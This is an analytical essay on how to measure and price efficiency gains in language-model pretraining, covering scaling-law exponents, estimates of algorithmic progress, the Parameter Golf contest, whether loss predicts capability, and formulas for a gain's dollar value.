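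If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and m is the same at every size. The two curves are then parallel when plotted on logarithmic axes with E subtracted. If the new method has the larger exponent, its curve is steeper and m grows with compute. If it has the smaller exponent, m shrinks as compute grows and eventually falls below 1, at which point the new method is worse.

Suppose a new method gives a 1.2-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and the old method's exponent is 0.178, from the corrected Chinchilla fit. If the new method's exponent is 0.181, a millionfold increase in compute, to 10^26 FLOP, multiplies the gain m by 1,000,000^(1 − 0.178 ÷ 0.181), or 1.26, and raises it to 1.51.

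| Exponent of the new method | m at 10^20 FLOP | m at 10^23 FLOP | m at 10^26 FLOP | Compute saved at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.95 | −6% |
| 0.178 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 17% |
| 0.181 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 34% |

The exponents in the table differ by less than 2% between adjacent rows, yet one method saves a third of the compute and another wastes some. A researcher who tested only at 10^20 FLOP could not tell the three methods apart, because each lowers the loss by about 0.02 there. At 10^18 FLOP the reductions would be 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03, which differ enough to measure, but only with careful tuning and repeated runs. Even with 240 runs, the corrected Chinchilla fit has an uncertainty of roughly 0.007 in the exponent, more than twice the difference between adjacent rows. Comparing two methods on the same text at the same sizes cancels part of that error.

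Rankings can also reverse over a much smaller range. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times a developer with limited text should repeat it. For a model with 35 million parameters, 36 passes over text derived from Wikipedia gave a lower loss than 24. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 passes than with 36. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters, but a loss 0.104 higher at 80 million.

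### Weak baselines

The multiplier also comes out too high if the old method has poor settings. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* for optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Researchers had reported that a series of replacements for AdamW, the standard optimiser, were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Several of these studies took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, AdamW itself became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Tuning the baseline better could therefore eliminate a reported twofold gain.

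They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately. None of the ten was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the speedup was only about 1.1 times. They also found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times late in a run, as the learning rate falls, so the optimiser that is ahead in an unfinished run may not be ahead at the end.

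Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the advantage doesn't have to shrink. They tested three newer optimisers, including two from Wen's study, and found a steady gain of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain depended on correctly adjusting two settings, the learning rate and weight decay, as the model grew, and it quickly vanished when they were scaled wrongly.

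Both results may be right under their own conditions. Wen's figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the compute-optimal amount of text, while Qiu's scaling rules are for compute-optimal training. Wen's condition is closer to current practice, since developers train their models on more text than is compute-optimal. But the largest run in that comparison used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, some 70,000 times less than the example run, and neither study can show what happens at 10^26 FLOP.

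Tuning matters even more when the gain is small. Under Kaplan's exponent, a poor setting that raises the loss by 0.05% wastes as much compute as a method that is 1% more efficient saves. A researcher who tries twenty learning rates for the new method and five for the old one could easily produce a difference in loss of that size.

### How fast methods have improved

The two main studies of past progress also differ in whether they treat the multiplier as constant or changing. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues fitted a version of the Chinchilla law to the published losses of 231 models on three standard collections of text. In this version, every parameter and every token becomes more effective each year, so a model from 2020 counts as larger than a model from 2015 with the same number of parameters.

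"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates, in its preferred fit, that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. By the paper's extrapolation, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, while the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. The paper attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5% to 40% to better methods. These shares are based on Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over every possible order of adding the factors.

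Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each older version needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

They also trained LSTMs, the networks that most language models used before the Transformer appeared in 2017. All the changes from an LSTM to a modern Transformer together gave a gain of 7.9 times at about 10^15 FLOP. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

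Most of the remaining gain appears only in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023:

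| Change | Multiplier at 2023 compute | Share of the gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because multipliers multiply while their logarithms add up. The logarithm of 352 is 72% of the logarithm of 3,360.

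Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from the other improvements as constant, which may understate them. Their Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, which they consider nearly the same as 0.093. By the formula above, even that difference would raise a multiplier 1.8-fold over a millionfold increase in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 2 for mixture of experts is probably too low. Two other studies estimated factors of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP, respectively, and both found that the factor grows with compute.

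### Where the two studies conflict

Ho and Gundlach agree that a large model in 2023 needed thousands of times less compute than it would have with the methods of a decade earlier. They differ on what would have happened if nobody had built larger models. In Ho's formula, a developer with a tiny fixed budget gets the same 22,000-fold gain as everyone else, while on Gundlach's curves that developer gets only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP. Most of the apparent yearly progress came from training ever larger Transformers, whose advantage over LSTMs grows with size even without new inventions.

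Their estimates conflict most directly on the Transformer. Ho and colleagues put its multiplier at 7.2 for a run of 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7, which would make it about a fifth of all progress, measured in logarithms. Gundlach's figure is 352 at much less compute. In Ho's preferred formula, every kind of network has the same exponents, and the Transformer reduces loss by a fixed percentage. If the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, most of that growth would appear in the formula as an effect of the passage of time. Ho and colleagues warned about this problem. They also fitted versions with changing exponents, which predicted the data nearly as well, so the published results cannot settle whether the advantage grows with scale.

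Gundlach's experiments measure the exponents directly, so they are better evidence that the LSTM curve is flatter, but they are weak evidence for the exact multipliers. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating the curve by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have done little of this work for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

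Another weakness of Ho's trend is the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimated rate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Gundlach's result means that a method with a steeper curve will save a developer more in a very large run than it did in the tests. Such methods are easy to miss, because they may look unremarkable on small models, or even worse than the old method. The result also means that a yearly rate of efficiency gain depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2,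 so a developer who already uses Transformers gets none of that yearly growth.

### Estimates from benchmarks

Loss on a fixed text misses much of what developers now work on, and most tests of ability are useful for only a few years before models reach the top score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, the scale can be used to compare two models that had no test in common.

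They then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods. Meta's developers trained each generation of Llama models at several sizes with the same methods and data, so the differences in ability within a generation show the effect of extra compute. They counted any improvement that compute didn't explain as progress in methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls 6-fold a year. The estimate was about 9-fold when they looked only at the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable ones.

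Both figures depend heavily on how much ability rises with extra compute. The first Llama generation implies a rate of 5, Llama 2 a rate of 4, and Llama 3.1 a rate of 20. The last is highest because ability rose least with compute in that family. Allowing for statistical error, the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that better methods help small and large runs equally, which Gundlach's experiments call into question.

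In controlled experiments, Patel and Han found a lower rate than Ho's. When they compared the 2019 design and data directly with those of 2025, efficiency had grown 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate factors of 12 for better data and 3.7 for better model designs would give 44, which is another sign that multiplying separately measured gains overstates the total. They think their rate is lower partly because many improvements matter only for larger models or longer texts.

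None of these estimates covers reinforcement learning well, since developers publish little about the compute they use for it. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at some of its attempts before training can reinforce the successes. If a small model never solves a problem, researchers can't use it to compare two methods of rewarding solutions.

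### Which improvements count

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that people quoting these rates mix up several kinds of improvement. Excluding the Transformer, Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning algorithm itself, such as new architectures and optimisers, have brought a gain of less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 1.3 times a year. Byrnes counts separately the methods that make long contexts practical, the engineering that keeps chips busy, better training data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that give models new abilities and can't easily be expressed as a saving. Byrnes writes as an outsider to the field and presents the figures as guesses.

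Gains from engineering are easy to count twice. Suppose a developer reaches 60% utilisation, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilisation to 40%. Engineers work until it is back at 60%. They have raised the number of useful operations by half, and the developer might report a multiplier of 1.5. But utilisation is only back where it was the year before, so the year's growth in compute already includes their work, and multiplying that growth by 1.5 would count the work twice. The same error is possible in the cost formula for AGI, because it divides by both the progress in methods and the FLOP that a dollar buys. If engineers make a method work in lower precision on a new chip, the saving should be counted in only one of the two.

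Byrnes suspects that this explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that methods and engineering were improving about fourfold a year. Seven years at that rate would be a 16,000-fold improvement, which Byrnes finds impossible to account for. But Amodei was describing the current rate and said it had probably sped up, so the seven-year total may not be a fair test of his estimate. Engineering gains have a limit, since utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

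The cost of reproducing GPT-2 shows how the kinds of improvement combine. OpenAI trained this model in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that came to about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reported that his program nanochat could match the model's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, using eight H100s for three hours. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

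| Improvement | Factor over seven years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Engineering for the particular chips | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| All together | 600 | 2.5 |

Only the 600 is a measurement. Byrnes took the hardware factor from a general trend and chose the others to see whether plausible values could explain the total. They can, so the fall in cost is compatible with quite slow progress in learning algorithms. Using 2.5 as the rate for methods and then allowing separately for cheaper chips would count the sixfold fall in hardware costs twice. The comparison also covers only one low level of performance, so it doesn't show how the gains change with scale.

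Better data is the largest factor in the table, and the hardest to separate from method. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models needed less text because their algorithms learned more from it or because the text was better. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages with little filtering. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would still be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that, so all of Qwen3's advantage on the usual tests looks like greater efficiency.

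Better data can save compute, but the saving may not last at full scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection helps small models most because small models have little capacity to waste, while large models have room for poorer text and need far more text than strict filtering leaves. Forethought cites a study that found that filtering helped less as compute grew, until using all the data was best.

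Distillation also inflates the measured gain if the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute, which looks like a 33-fold gain.

The next table lists the yearly rates. It includes two more 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's review, one by Aaron Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. It also gives the reviewer's own guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining.

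| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on fixed texts | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, at the compute of notable models | 2.1 | – |
| Patel and Han | Easy tests, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Ability across 38 tests | 6 | 1–50 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2–40 |
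| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI's reviewer | All training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Amodei | Methods and engineering | 4 | – |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithm only | 1.3 | – |
| Karpathy | Dollar cost of matching GPT-2 | 2.5 | – |

The ranges don't all cover the same things. Patel and Han's is narrow because it covers only the noise in their own experiment, and they expect the real uncertainty to be larger. The higher rates mostly come from test scores and include gains from better data and some work after pretraining. The lowest come from small models or from the learning algorithm alone. The earlier cost estimates assume threefold yearly progress, which lies within most of the wider ranges. But that rate combines progress in methods and data across training runs of growing size, so a team that works only on learning algorithms should expect to contribute much less.

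### The Parameter Golf contest

A contest that OpenAI opened in March 2026 produced a large, well-documented gain under conditions very unlike a full-sized run. According to *Parameter Golf*, an account of the contest, entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train the best language model they could, and the finished model had to fit into 16 million bytes. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244 bits per byte on web text, and after six weeks the best valid entry scored 1.0565, 14% lower.

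At 40% utilisation, ten minutes on eight H100s is about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, some 50 million times less than the example run. Kaplan's exponent would convert the 14% into a 19-fold saving in compute. But Kaplan's law assumes that model size grows with compute, which the rules did not allow. A model of fixed size eventually stops improving, so the starting model might never reach 1.0565, in which case m would be undefined. Every entry also trained for the same time, so the contest gives only one point on each curve, which is not enough to measure a slope.

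Some of the apparent progress came from errors. Shortly before the deadline, several entries beat a record of 1.0576 by 0.011 to 0.015, or a little over 1%. Many entrants had copied a data script with a faulty default, so their models had trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents. The organisers disqualified these entries. Earlier, some entrants had reported scores below 1.0 using a formula whose probabilities added up to more than 1.

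Many of the valid gains came from working around the size limit. Entrants found better ways to store each parameter in about six bits, which left room for more parameters. They also increased the vocabulary from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, but full-sized models already have far larger ones, such as the 152,000-token vocabulary described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The best entries also kept adjusting the model during the test, using text it had already predicted. This improves the score without reducing the compute needed for training.

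One technique, repeating layers, does have evidence from larger runs. The best entries passed each token through the same three layers three times, so each token went through 17 layers while the model stored only 11. To save time, they switched the repetition on only after the first 35% of training. Chen and colleagues tested a similar design in their scaling study, and its advantage over a standard Transformer grew with compute, starting from a multiplier of 1.36 at 10^20 FLOP. But the version that added new layers instead of repeating old ones had a multiplier of 1.55 at that scale. It needs more storage, which the contest ruled out but a large developer can easily provide.

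## Checking that a lower loss means a more capable model

Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, but customers pay for working software, correct answers and finished tasks, and a developer trying to build AGI wants the same things from its models. A method that reaches a given loss with less compute is therefore worth what the multiplier m suggests only if models with equal losses are about equally good at such work.

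In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how well loss indicates a model's ability. They were discussing whether to use loss to set a limit on AI development, but their evidence is also relevant to how much an improvement in training is worth.

### The case for loss

Pachocki argues that the various techniques in AI, which can seem aimed at separate abilities, mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. He treats prediction as equivalent to compression. A token takes about one bit to store if the model gave it a probability of one-half, but about ten bits if the probability was one in a thousand. A better predictor therefore makes a smaller file, and the model has to capture more of whatever produced the text to shrink the file further. For example, working out what a program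 does helps the model predict the number that the program prints.

Pachocki also points to the abilities that appeared as OpenAI's loss fell, such as major mathematical results at about 0.76. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI changed much else about its models over the same years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki predicts further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't name them.

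Controlled experiments give better support. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They compared each model's loss with its average error on 17 tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, and found that this formula fits well:

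average error = a − b × e^(−c × loss)

The constants a, b and c come from the fit. When the loss is high, the last term is close to zero and the error is close to a, the level of a very poor model. The term grows faster and faster as the loss falls, so the same reduction in loss lowers the error more for a good model than for a poor one. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point, using runs that together took a twentieth of the compute used to train that model.

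The formula predicts average error over many tasks, but errors on a single task were hard to predict. The relationship held only among models trained on the same data. Gadre and colleagues chose tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters already beat chance by at least ten points, so the result doesn't cover abilities that appear only in much larger models. The study also didn't involve reinforcement learning.

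The formula also shows why tests on tasks can't replace measurements of loss. With the made-up values a = 0.85, b = 2 and c = 0.75, the average error is 40.4% at a loss of 2.00 and 39.7% at a loss 1% lower. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, a 1% saving in compute corresponds to a fall in loss of only about 0.0003, which would change the error by about 0.01 percentage points. A test would need about 24 million questions for its standard error to be that small.

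### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study, replied to Pachocki with pairs of models that have almost the same loss but different abilities. His figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists in Japanese, use an index that Anthropic developed for its own models. According to *Epoch AI*, an online entry about the research group, Anthropic adapted it from the Epoch Capabilities Index and added hundreds of mostly internal tests. The Epoch index combines many public tests using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The table also gives Epoch AI's published scores for the same models.

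| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

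The two indexes aren't directly comparable, and their agreement isn't fully independent because they share data on many models. But both show the same large gaps. GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by about 20 points in ability.

GPT-4.5 is the hardest case for valuing a model by its loss. Its loss is lower than o3's by an amount that, under the 2020 power law, would take about 1.8 times the compute to achieve. Yet o3 scores 9.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That is about eight months of progress at 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI measures for the frontier since the appearance of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

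The table also somewhat supports Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and from the first to the second, the loss fell by 0.028 while ability rose by about 9 or 10 points. GPT-4.5 came out nine months later and probably also benefited from better post-training, so its lower loss may not explain the whole increase.

DeepSeek provides a cleaner example of the gap between loss and capability, because it made its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. It released the two less than a month apart, and Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.7 and V3 at 133.1. Over a longer period, OpenAI's models rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 to 153.3 with GPT-5.2, while their loss barely changed. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models.

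These pairs show that ability can rise without a lower loss, but they don't show how much of the usual rate of progress happens this way. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this share for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He corrected the losses for differences between tokenisers and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that rate (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on a lower loss.

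If that is right, Pachocki's and Kaplan's explanations each account for about half of the recent progress. Ivanov got similar results whether he measured loss on web pages, code or other text, so the choice of test text is less likely to have produced the pattern. But the release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time, including distillation and training aimed at the tests. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

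### How reasoning and reinforcement learning create the gap

Reinforcement learning leaves the base model's loss unchanged. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki acknowledges that longer reasoning doesn't lower it either. A model asked to multiply 4,718 by 3,926 and answer at once must get every digit right with very little calculation. If it first writes out the partial products and adds them up, it replaces a few hard predictions with many easy ones. Reinforcement learning makes useful steps like these more common and teaches the model to check its work and abandon bad approaches.

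Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning at a given length, and it can also make longer reasoning worthwhile. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord tried to work out how much of the gain comes from each. He found that both had helped when developers first turned base models into reasoning models, but that most of the gain came from longer reasoning. In one example the reasoning became about 30 times as long.

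He then compared the slopes of OpenAI's charts for o1, which show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reasoning for 100 times as long typically raises a score from 20% to 80%, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Later results for o3 fit this pattern, as its score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

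Ord combined these slopes with other researchers' estimates of how longer reasoning compares with more training:

| Way of adding compute | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% on AIME | Increase that matches 100 times the pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The figures are rough because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, most of the evidence comes from mathematics tests, and the last column depends on two uncertain conversions.

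At first, developers could improve models by scaling up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they had used so little of it before. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected the gains that needed little extra compute to run out soon after GPT-5 and thought that the growth of pretraining had stalled.

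The trend that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's losses shows that pretraining has since recovered. Progress in ability hasn't slowed. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. This rise doesn't refute Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning, since outsiders don't know how much compute developers added.

His exchange rates also give a reason to keep valuing pretraining gains. If they hold for small changes, 1% more effective compute in pretraining helps as much as 1.5% longer reasoning or 3% more reinforcement learning. Users pay for longer reasoning on every question, while the developer pays for pretraining once. A lower loss may therefore be useful even if it doesn't raise the top test score, because the model can reach the same answers with less reasoning.

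The timing of developers' progress fits the idea that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the gap. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of notes, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code, and the dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

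### Ways to distort the measure

According to oaoage, Kaplan also argues that if developers agreed on a limit for loss, a developer could shift the number by changing how it arranges training or formats the evaluation. A limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. That move would make loss a worse guide to ability.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how loss can misrepresent capability. A model could be extremely capable without ever writing the letter Z. If it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text with such a token is infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but developers could find subtler ones, such as changing the tokeniser in odd ways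 or including training data that raises the loss and is hard to correct for. Developers could also have a legitimate reason to train for something other than next-token prediction, such as predicting several tokens at once, which might make it unclear whether anyone was cheating.

These tricks make a model look worse than it is, which helps a developer stay under a limit. A research team that wants to show a saving has the opposite incentive, to make its loss look low. It can do this without being dishonest, by choosing training data that resembles the test text. Auditors who check for hidden ability would not catch that, so the team also needs to test the model on tasks it did not use to choose the data.

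Both sides concede a good deal. Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki himself raises:

- It is hard to compare losses between developers.
- A loss does not translate directly into the evaluations that people act on.
- It misses advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

Kaplan calls loss an "excellent research tool" and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks developers can compare the slopes of their loss curves even if they can't compare the levels. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further work after pretraining could already turn today's base models into an AI better than the best human AI researchers. They still support a limit on loss, preferably as one measure among several.

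Kaplan's objections apply much less when one company compares two pretraining methods using the same data, tokeniser and test text. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model knowledge and later training as what lets it use that knowledge. On this view, loss measures the result of pretraining reasonably well, and the remaining question is whether later training can make equally good use of both models.

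### What ten times the effective compute buys

Even a perfect measurement of effective compute doesn't say how much more useful a model becomes. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* attempts a conversion for AI that already matches the best human professionals. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that ten times the effective compute would buy all of the following together:

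- three times as many copies of the model running at once
- 1.25 times the speed
- a twentyfold improvement in rank within a profession, such as from 1,000th to 50th

The author prefers to express the improvement in quality as about 1.2 standard deviations of ability among people in the profession. In a profession of 2 million people, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone four above ranks 63rd. Each further standard deviation divides the rank by a larger factor, so the two versions of the estimate differ more for AI far above human level.

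The estimate of 1.2 standard deviations comes from a few comparisons. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and by 0.5 on the SAT, a college admission test. The author guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests, with perhaps ten times the compute at each step. Looser comparisons with human brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest two to six standard deviations, well above the author's estimate.

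The author calls the post more speculative than usual and gives the estimate "huge error bars". The extra compute for o3 went into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan's figures show that its loss is almost the same as o1's. Comparing the two models therefore shows the effect of more reinforcement learning, but not the benefit of a more efficient pretraining method. The exam scores compare pretraining more directly, but GPT-4 cost more to run than GPT-3.5, so they don't show that a developer would get extra copies and speed as well as higher quality.

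A 1% saving would change ability too little for any test to detect. It is a multiplier of 1.01, which, on a log scale, is 0.0043 of a tenfold increase. By the conversion, that would improve quality by about 0.005 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from 1,000th to 987th in rank, with 0.5% more copies and 0.1% more speed.

### Pricing the gain and checking it

A developer can deal with these problems by using loss to set the price of a pretraining gain and tasks to check that the price is right:

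1. Train models with the old and new methods until they reach the same loss, on the same test text and with the same data mix. The difference in compute gives the provisional saving.
2. Give both models the same reinforcement learning, with the same problems and the same amount of compute.
3. Test both on tasks that the researchers did not use to develop the method, with the same limit on the length of reasoning. Without that limit, a weaker model could make up the difference by reasoning for longer, and users would pay for it.
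4. If the new model does worse, measure how much extra reinforcement learning it needs to catch up, and subtract the cost from the saving.

Suppose a new method saves 5% of a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP, which is 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the resulting model needs an extra 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to match the old one, the saving falls to 3%. If the chips also run at half their pretraining utilisation during reinforcement learning, the extra work takes as much chip time as 4 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, and the saving falls to 1%.

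Models with equal losses could still differ in capability in several ways. A design that uses less compute might predict short passages just as well but lose track of a calculation 100,000 tokens long. A new data mix could lower the loss on ordinary text while containing less of the mathematics that later training builds on. The comparison should therefore change either the data or the method, but not both.

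With 1,000 questions and a success rate of 50%, the standard error of a score is 1.6 percentage points, so researchers can detect a method that does serious harm but cannot confirm a gain of 1%. They have a better chance of detecting small gains if they test several together. They also need models large enough to solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning begins.

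## Turning the gain into dollars

Take a developer who has planned a training run costing X and has a new method with a compute multiplier of m. If the developer trains the planned model and no more, the run costs X ÷ m:

saving at equal performance = X − X ÷ m = X × (1 − 1/m)

If the developer spends X anyway, the run achieves what would have cost m × X with the old method. The gain is then worth the price of the extra compute it replaces:

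value at equal budget = m × X − X = X × (m − 1)

The first formula suits a developer with a fixed target, such as matching an existing model. The second suits a developer that trains the best model it can on a set budget, as the leading developers mostly do.

For a gain of 1%, the choice of formula hardly matters. On the $140 million example run, the saving is $1.39 million and the value at equal budget is $1.40 million. For a multiplier of 10, they are $126 million and $1.26 billion. The saving can never exceed the cost of the run, but the value at equal budget has no upper limit.

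That makes the second formula easy to misuse. A developer who would never have paid $1.4 billion for the old method's version of the run has not gained $1.26 billion. A fairer estimate uses the amount of compute the developer would buy at each price between the old and the new. If the developer would spend X at every price, the total benefit over that range is X × ln m, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the tenfold gain, this is $322 million.

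The argument about AGI uses the first formula because it assumes AGI is a fixed level of performance that costs X to reach. But if developers train AGI as soon as they can afford it, they will spend their whole budget regardless, and a better method will let them train it sooner instead of saving them money. With the cost of a given result falling fourfold a year, a 1% gain makes the run affordable two to three days sooner.

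### Two kinds of 1%

The next table applies both formulas to a 1% gain in compute efficiency (m = 1.01) and to a 1% fall in loss from 2.00, converted with the three scaling laws.

| Improvement | Spending it applies to | m | Saving at equal performance | Value at equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% compute gain | $140 million run | 1.01 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| 1% compute gain | $1 billion run | 1.01 | $9.9 million | $10 million |
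| 1% compute gain | $40 billion a year | 1.01 | $396 million | $400 million |
| 1% lower loss, Kaplan | $140 million run | 1.22 | $25 million | $31 million |
| 1% lower loss, Hoffmann | $140 million run | 1.55 | $49 million | $76 million |
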